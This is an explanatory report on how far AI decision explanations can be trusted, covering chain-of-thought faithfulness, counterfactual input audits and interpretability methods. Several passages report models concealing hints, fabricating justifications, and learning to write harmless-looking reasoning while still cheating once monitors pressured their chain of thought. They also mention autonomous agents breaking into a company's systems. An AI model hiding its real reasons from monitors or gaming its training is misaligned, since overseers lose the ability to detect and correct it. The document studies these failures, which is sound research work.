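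Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In a separate experiment, training on difficult mathematics and coding problems raised the faithfulness rate at first, but the rate never passed 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

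*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint depended heavily on the type of hint. It did so in only 35.5% of switches when the hint said that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. This is discouraging for decisions about people, because a loan file is much more likely to contain an earlier refusal or a colleague's opinion than an answer taken without permission.

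### How far the rates can be trusted

Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. A single percentage therefore applies to a particular test of R1 and is not a general rating of its honesty.

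The method of judging alone can change the result considerably. Young reports that the choice of classifier, the method for deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, changed the overall rate by up to 12.9 percentage points. A search for telltale phrases, with a panel of three language models to settle unclear cases, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 69.7%. The gap was wider for some models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the phrase search (98.9%) but seventh when Claude was the judge (68.3%).

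Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave most things out. Either way, an applicant whose letter came from the final answer could fail to learn of an influence written down in the reasoning.

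Hint tests may also overstate how unfaithful models are, a caution Barez and colleagues credit to Zaman and Srivastava. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other factors that contributed to the answer, in which case it is incomplete but not false. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its study were artificial and did not require written reasoning, and that models might find it harder to omit their real reasons on difficult tasks. Newer Claude models also follow wrong hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

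In at least one case, though, researchers could tell that the reasoning was false. Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

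A high faithfulness rate is also limited evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that even when the reasoning mentions the hint, it may include steps that had no effect or leave out other influences that nobody planted.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affected its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. They found that its effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that is asked for the square root of 144 and still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its reasoning.

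Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar test to 16 more recent models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered 486 medical questions, deleting any one sentence changed the answer less than 2% of the time. But for OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks.

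Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that the answer needs. But a step can contribute to an answer even if the answer would be the same without it. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps, any one of which was enough to produce the answer "negative". Deleting one step shows only that the others could replace it. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, is a clearer example. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 94 percentage points, so the reasoning was useful as a whole, yet deleting a single sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

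Planting a mistake avoids part of this problem, because the text then points towards a different answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. If the model followed the altered step, it would usually end up with a wrong answer. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, depended heavily on the task:

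| Task | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematics problems had altered numbers and the other tasks had altered statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations and found that the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of mistake. Altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

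This suggests that a model depends more on its written reasoning when a task is hard for it. A second small model showed the same pattern, but the pattern was weaker in a third, which had learned from a reasoning model and was better at recovering from planted mistakes. Recovery is ambiguous evidence, because a model that ignores a planted mistake may be good at rejecting bad text, and its own reasoning might still have influenced it.

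Chen and colleagues found that reasoning was less likely to mention a hint when the question was harder. This does not necessarily conflict with Jia and Mu's result, because Jia and Mu measured whether the text affected the answer, while Chen and colleagues measured whether the text mentioned a particular influence. A model could depend on every step of an argument and still leave out the hint that led to the argument.

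### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is already set before its chain of thought begins, the chain of thought may work like an explanation written afterwards. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such cases in five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. They recorded each model's internal activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. Using a set of practice questions, they calculated the average difference between the activity before a "yes" and before a "no". They used this difference to score each new question.

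On three of the four tasks, the scores predicted the models' answers well. Given one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the score put them in the right order more than 90% of the time for 14 of the 15 pairings of model and task. On the fourth task, logical deduction, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on this task, so the models were probably working out more of the answer as they wrote.

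Predicting an answer does not show that the model has committed to it, so Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" pattern to the network's activity while it wrote. This changed the answer more often than adding an equally strong random pattern did. One model that had been answering a sports question correctly changed its answer and wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

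The early answer was not always final. Replacing the whole chain of thought with dots changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings. But on questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of each model's answers, even though the models hardly needed to reason to answer them. The intervention on the network's activity had little effect in a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, so their results may not extend to models trained to reason at length.

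### Four criteria for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria that a chain of thought should meet if it is to count as a faithful explanation. In the case of the loan, they would mean the following:

- Causal relevance: each step affects the conclusion. If replacing "her debts are high" with "her debts are low" would leave the refusal unchanged, that step is irrelevant.
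- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. A refusal that really came from a manager's note in the file fails this test.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the conclusion, though it need not list every calculation.
- Soundness: the steps meet the appropriate standards of good reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three criteria, because an accurate report of a model's bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, although they also describe the four criteria as jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as part of whether the decision was justified.

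A careful reader can spot some failures. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The written mistake cannot have led to the right answer. The explanation of 36 + 59 had no such inconsistency, so only examining the network could expose it as false. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used experiments inside models to show that the concepts that drive an answer do not always appear in the chain of thought.

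Barez and colleagues think the gap between the reasons a language model gives and the reasons it acted on comes partly from the model's design. A network runs many calculations in parallel, and several of them may lead to the same answer, while a chain of thought has to be a single sequence of text. Training models to give more faithful explanations has had only partial success.

They also collected 1,000 papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, to see how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations, and used GPT-4o to sort the papers by the claims they made. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. The share was 40% for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 23% for law and finance (3 of 13). GPT-4o worked from excerpts and the field groups were small, so the overall figure is more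 informative than the comparison between fields. The sample also predates the 2026 experiments, and researchers may have become more careful since.

People rationalise too, but Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of a model because a person's account in an important matter can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, whereas people often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Training can also teach a model to pursue an aim that never appears in its text. An examiner may inspect the inside of a model, which nobody may do to a loan officer. A regulator can still hold a lender to a rationale that the lender has adopted as its own, whatever produced it.

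### Reasoning as a warning sign

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to search it for signs that a model is cheating on its task, and a monitor needs only some evidence of cheating to appear in the text. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that chains of thought could reveal models exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Serious misbehaviour may also require planning that a model cannot easily do without writing it down.

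This makes the text much better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If the lender's model wrote that it had marked the applicant down for her age, the lender would have a strong reason to investigate, but the model might have used her age even if the text did not mention it.

Training can make the absence of suspicious reasoning even less informative. When Baker and colleagues also rewarded models for reasoning that the monitor found harmless, the models learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. Google later found a similar effect in a training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning.

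Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had counted only the mentions would have thought the model was cheating less.

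This run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the affected run. At the end of the affected run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so a monitor would have remained useful.

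Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. An auditor who wants to rely on a model's reasoning would therefore need the developer's training records, because the reasoning text does not show whether training has discouraged the model from mentioning certain things.

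## What can be established by changing the inputs and watching the output?

An expert who can rerun the lender's model can halve the applicant's debts, leave the rest of her file unchanged, and see whether her score changes. If it does, her debts made a difference to it. The expert does not have to rely on reasons given by the lender or a language model.

Civil rights organisations tested landlords this way long before anyone used the method on software. In a paired housing test, two trained testers of different races, with matching incomes, jobs and references, ask about the same flat. Stewart notes that American testers have worked under the Fair Housing Act since 1968. Researchers adapted the method to hiring by sending employers made-up résumés. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned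 white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés. Those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls from employers.

Researchers testing landlords for racial discrimination need many pairs of testers before they can attribute a difference in treatment to race, because two testers never behave identically and a landlord may have let the flat between their visits. Most scoring software, however, gives the same file the same score every time, and an auditor can submit two files that differ in exactly one entry. A single pair of runs can therefore show whether that change affected one applicant's score, although the result may differ for the next applicant.

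### Measuring an input's influence

Halving the applicant's debts tests only one alternative. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed replacing an input with many values drawn at random from the population and measuring the average effect. The influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Q is the quantity the auditor wants to measure, such as one person's chance of approval or the share of women an employer hires. X stands for the real files, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same files with input i replaced by a random value. A negative result means the real values of input i counted against the people concerned.

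Suppose the loan applicant's expert replaces the applicant's debts with those of randomly chosen borrowers, and the model approves 40% of the altered files. Her chance of approval is 0 with her own debts and 0.40 with random ones, so her debts have an influence of 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Datta, Sen and Zick show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random draws are enough to estimate this influence to within ε with probability 1 − δ. About 740 draws are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the dataset's size.

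Randomising an input also separates its effect from the effects of inputs correlated with it. Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose software approves 20% of female applicants. The software receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights. Men on average lift more, so comparing the hiring rates of men and women cannot show which input is responsible for any difference. When an analyst gives every woman a random entry for sex, unconnected to her lifting ability, the number of women approved does not change. Randomising lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The software is therefore using lifting ability, which an American employer might be able to defend in court as a business necessity.

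The same method can identify proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a trait the model does not receive. A lender may delete race from its files and still have a racial gap in approvals because the model uses postcodes. An auditor can randomise each remaining input in turn and check whether the gap shrinks.

As with SHAP, the figure depends on the comparison the auditor chooses. Replacing the applicant's debts with those of a neighbour who got a loan would help explain why the lender treated the two differently. Replacing them with random debts would compare her with borrowers in general.

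### The effect of an entry and the effect of a trait

At the moving company, the entry for sex had no influence, but being a woman could still have affected an applicant's chances. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains that Quantitative Input Influence captures the explicit use of a feature but not its use through correlated features. Suppose a woman's school had steered girls away from weight training. Had she been a boy, she might have been able to lift more and got the job. The analyst's test could not detect this because it kept her lifting ability fixed.

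Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva dealt with this second kind of claim in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). On their definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, after everything that depends on group membership has changed to match. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative a′. Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the trait, a is the person's actual group and x is the rest of her file. U stands for background factors that the trait does not affect. The arrows mean that the trait has been set to a certain value and its consequences worked out.

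Working out how a person's other inputs would differ if a trait such as sex were different requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about how the trait shapes those inputs. Suppose a lender has no record of anyone's sex and approves everyone who earns at least £32,000. It refuses a woman who earns £30,000. If the causal model implies that a man with her background would earn £5,000 more, he would earn £35,000 and get the loan, so the refusal fails the test. If the model implies a difference of only £1,000, he would earn £31,000 and also be refused, so the same decision passes.

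Running the lender's software could not show which figure is right, because the figure describes the labour market. An input test can establish that an entry causes the model's output, but the claim that a trait caused a person's treatment also needs evidence about the world outside the model, and people can reasonably disagree about that evidence. Similarly, the résumé experiments show how employers respond to a name that suggests a race, but not how discrimination earlier in life affected what a real applicant could put on her résumé.

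### When either of two causes would have been enough

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The simplest input test applies the same question to an entry in a file, and it can give the wrong answer when two causes are present and either would have been enough. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with debts above a limit and everyone with less than two years of credit history, and the applicant fails on both counts. The lender would still refuse her if only her debts were halved or only her history were lengthened, so she might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

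Cases where no single input influences the result may be common. Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and examined 19,537 of them. For more than half, no single input had any influence. They therefore also randomise inputs in groups, and use Shapley values to divide a group's effect among its members. This requires many more tests. A file with 20 entries has 190 possible pairs, in addition to larger groups.

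The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out a more refined test in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Roughly, something is an actual cause of an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome under some suitable variation of the other facts. If the applicant's debts were acceptable, her short credit history alone would decide whether she got the loan, so her history counts as a cause of the refusal. By the same reasoning, so do her debts. Much of the difficulty is in specifying which variations are suitable, since a loose rule would count irrelevant facts as causes.

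*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) applies this kind of reasoning to records of what several computer programs did. In its example, a user logs in to a server only if at least two of three verification services, called "notaries", confirm that the server is genuine. All three falsely confirm an impostor, who steals the user's password. Changing any one notary's answer would not have prevented the theft, because the other two confirmations would have been enough.

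Under their definition, a cause is a minimal set of recorded actions that would still have produced the breach whatever the remaining actions had returned. Any two of the lies, together with the other steps the theft required, form such a set, so there are three sets and every notary appears in two of them. An investigator can therefore say that each notary helped to cause the theft, even though none could have prevented it alone. This analysis requires a log of what each program did and the ability to rerun the programs with changes.

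Breaking a rule is different from causing the harm. Datta, Garg and colleagues mention the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks before flying and the plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but a part that the maintenance staff had failed to replace caused the dive.

### Letting applicants run the tests

Most people who receive an automated refusal have no way to run the model. In March 2026, Stewart proposed that they should have a legal right to do so, called "counterfactual interrogation". The affected person would choose which inputs to change, whereas the organisation selects the counterfactual explanation it gives.

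The right would apply whenever an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, including one that a human officially made. The person would have 30 days to ask for access. The organisation would have to provide the version that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. For each altered application, the person would see a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking, but nothing about the model's internals. Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

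- A change moves the application from rejection to acceptance, or the reverse.
- A change moves its ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- A change moves it by more than 5 points when it was within 10 points of the threshold.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart illustrates the proposal with an invented applicant, Maria, who is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The employer's software scores her at 0.42, and the threshold is 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time:

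| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older Java tools (J2EE, SOAP) to newer ones (Spring Boot, REST) | 0.69 |

Three of the changes take Maria past the threshold, so she can appeal. The employer must then explain why the software responds to these details. If the employer can say only that the software learned from past data, she wins the appeal.

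Maria's strongest evidence comes from changing the graduation year, but the altered application describes someone who graduated in 2011 and has 25 years of experience, which would be unusual in 2026. The model's training data may have included few such applications, so a high score for this one is weak evidence of how the model treats real younger applicants. Maria could change both entries together, but the employer could then say that she had removed relevant experience. Changing the name alters the apparent sex and ethnicity together, so it cannot show which one mattered.

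The employer could more easily defend a different score for the last change, because knowing Spring Boot is a different skill from knowing J2EE, and a firm that uses Spring Boot may have good reason to prefer it. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which versions of an application are equivalent. After public consultation, regulators would publish standard sets of changes that should not matter. In lending, these might include different ways of writing an address, while lenders might object that hourly and annual pay indicate different risks. An adjudicator would settle the remaining disputes, so a large change in score would not by itself prove that the scoring was unjustified.

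The numerical thresholds are provisional. Stewart estimates from informal testing that equivalent inputs already produce differences of 2 to 5 percentile points, but acknowledges that this estimate lacks peer-reviewed validation. By Stewart's figures, a 10-point threshold would send about 40% of changes to review, and a 20-point threshold about 8%.

### How many tests are enough?

Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries, to stop people from mapping the model and learning how to deceive it. A standard set of changes for race, sex, age and disability would use 10 to 15 of these queries and run automatically on request, which would help people who could not design their own tests. People could use the rest to test suspicions particular to their case, such as whether a gap year had counted against them.

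Fifty tests can easily miss a fault. Suppose 2% of all possible tests would reveal it, and an auditor picks tests independently and at random. Each test misses with probability 0.98, so all 50 miss with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The auditor would thus have a 36% chance of finding nothing, and would need 149 tests to get this below 5%. Fifty tests would almost always reveal a fault that showed up in 20% of tests. People also do better than chance when they have a good idea of where to look, as Maria did. But if she had spent all 50 queries estimating one entry's influence by random draws, the formula above would guarantee her estimate only to within about 0.19.

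*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that an auditor who never repeats a test will miss a fault. If w of N possible inputs reveal the fault and the auditor tries B of the N, that chance is C(N − w, B)/C(N, B), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 revealing inputs among 1,000, 50 tests miss them all about 35% of the time. Without other knowledge of the system, proving that no fault exists would require testing all 1,000 inputs, since the last one might be the only one that fails.

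An auditor who also receives explanations may need far fewer queries. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how to test whether a feature such as sex ever affects a model's decisions. One query is enough if the model is linear and each decision comes with the nearest file that would have received the opposite decision. A linear model approves files on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The difference between the two files is therefore proportional to the model's weights. If sex is the same in both files, its weight is zero and it never affects the decision.

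This works for straight-line distance but would fail with the distance Wachter and colleagues recommended for explanations, which favours changing only a few entries. Sex could then stay the same simply because changing another entry was easier.

Yadav and colleagues studied decision trees, which sort files through a series of questions. They had the model return the questions it applied to each file. The auditor checks whether any of them concerns sex and, if none does, alters the file to reach another branch. On data about credit card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries for a tree with 1,030 nodes, compared with 905 for random testing. Some other kinds of explanation gave no advantage in the worst case.

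All these savings depend on the model owner being truthful. The auditor could not tell if the owner answered all the queries using a model other than the one under audit. Checking explanations also takes queries. Yadav and colleagues found that, for one kind of explanation, an auditor who expects lies would do better to ignore the explanations and test at random.

### What outside testing misses

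A dishonest company could also recognise the tests. Stewart warns that it might hide differences on the standard changes while still discriminating against real applicants, as a carmaker might cheat on an emissions test. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators using unfamiliar changes, compulsory logs showing whether the system processed tests differently, and penalties. An applicant can check the test system herself by submitting her original file first. If it does not return her original score of 0.30, it is not reproducing her decision. A matching score is weaker evidence, because a company could return the true score for that file and false scores for the altered copies. Showing that the tested model is the deployed one requires evidence other than test outputs.

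Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how hard such deception is to detect. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. They trained a second network to pick out the false answers. Given only the final decisions, this network did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Adding the classifier's raw score and internal activity raised its detection score by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

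More access helped much less with measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own network was large enough, while seeing inside the model reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. The classifiers had five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the exact figures may not apply to a bank's model.

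Auditors call access to only a system's inputs and outputs "black-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum an audit needs, partly because it works for any type of model and shows how the system actually behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is not enough. A limited number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee their absence without further assumptions, and they are especially likely to miss a failure that only a rare or hidden trigger sets off. A tester with only black-box access cannot tell a model's behavior apart from the effects of the filters around it, or trace a fault to the training data. A system could also pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way.

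These positions are compatible, and a recent experiment supports both. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by submitting data and reading the predictions, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But of the problems it reported that could be checked by a program, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real but too small to count.

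The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written by the people who planted the flaws found all 24. GPT-6 Astra missed only one, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The experiment therefore shows that queries can find large flaws of an expected type, but it doesn't show how well they work for small or unexpected ones.

The company usually decides how much access an auditor gets. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the model owner's cooperation to see more than inputs and outputs. Sometimes investigators cannot even query the model. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only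 external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved.

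## Can experiments inside a model show how it reached a decision?

If two lending models give every file the same score, input tests cannot show which one subtracts a penalty for debt and which one compares the applicant with similar past borrowers. An expert with access to the models' internal calculations can try to tell them apart by changing an intermediate number, keeping the applicant's file the same, and seeing how the score responds.

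Nobody can set one of a loan officer's thoughts to a chosen value and replay the decision. A neural network, however, is a series of calculations on a computer, which can record or overwrite any intermediate number. A small network with two internal layers works like this:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the applicant's file and Y is her score. H₁ and H₂ are lists of internal numbers, called activations. Each equation defines how one quantity depends on earlier ones, so together they form a causal model. An intervention replaces part of one equation with a fixed value, such as zero for one number in H₂, and the later equations run as usual. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast such experiments with research on weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and change every variable precisely.

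Since the full list of calculations is unreadable, researchers look for a shorter description that people can follow, and use interventions to test whether it is true of the network.

### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

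1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".
3. Patched run: give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. More often, the output moves only part of the way, so researchers calculate

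recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the behaviour of interest in one of the runs, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome". A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The same experiment could work on the loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender's network scores the applicant's real file 0.30 and a copy with half the debts 0.50. Her expert uses the copy as the clean run and the real file as the corrupted one. The expert then reruns the real file with one component's value taken from the clean run, and the score rises to 0.45. The recovery is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.75, so changing that component alone produces three-quarters of the improvement from halving the debts.

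Repeating this for every component shows where the debts matter, but the recoveries need not add up to 1. A later component might have a recovery of 0.90 because it receives most of what the first one passes on.

The map also depends on which two inputs are compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language. Components that treat both inputs alike do not show up. The expert who compares two levels of debt could therefore miss the part of the network that responds to a short credit history, even if it contributed just as much to the refusal.

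Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the input instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda tried both on GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to see which layers recall facts. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping words.

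### Sufficient and necessary components

Copying a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can give different results. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect.

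The second case is like that of the applicant whose debts and credit history were each enough for a refusal, except that it occurs inside the model. In real language models, "backup" components become active when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An important component can therefore look fairly unimportant when researchers remove it.

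In ablation, researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see what stops working. They can run it on a single input, but it removes everything the component contributes, so it can't show which part of that contribution mattered. Setting the activation to zero may also give the component a value it never has in normal use.

### From components to circuits

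A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which are the components that move information from one word to another. The model's task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

To find a circuit, researchers first patch components one at a time and note which ones matter. They then use path patching, which lets a change reach only one later component, to learn which components affect each other directly. Finally, they corrupt everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the model still gives the right answer. The first step alone is not enough because it can miss important components. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads in GPT-2 Small individually and, with either of two common measures,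 found at most one of the three main heads that copy the correct name into the answer.

Programs can now do much of the search for a circuit. A circuit that passes the final check is enough to produce the behaviour on the sentences tested, but it may include parts that the behaviour does not need.

### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a second network to imitate part of the first. Its units, which they call features, often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. (These features are internal to the network, unlike the entries in a file that SHAP and LIME call features.)

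The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single input. Its points include the active features, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. This contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. Even a short input can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the points but reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by only 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

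For a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. The researchers close this gap by adding a correction for each input and by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine where information moves between words. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that input, but it may compute that output differently. The first graphs also did not explain the attention patterns themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

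A graph is therefore a hypothesis to test on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested one such graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

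If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would have been at least partly faithful but incomplete, because the model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The same method showed that the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false.

### When a simple model counts as an explanation

Causal abstraction sets a stricter test for an explanation. Researchers write a simple model of what they think the network is doing, match each step of the model to a part of the network, and make corresponding changes to both. The simple model counts as an explanation if the results match.

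*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network works like a simple model that adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. For 1, 2 and 3, the simple model calculates 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the first sum is 9. Using that 9 in place of the first sum in the calculation for 1, 2 and 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

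The researchers do the same to the network. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output.

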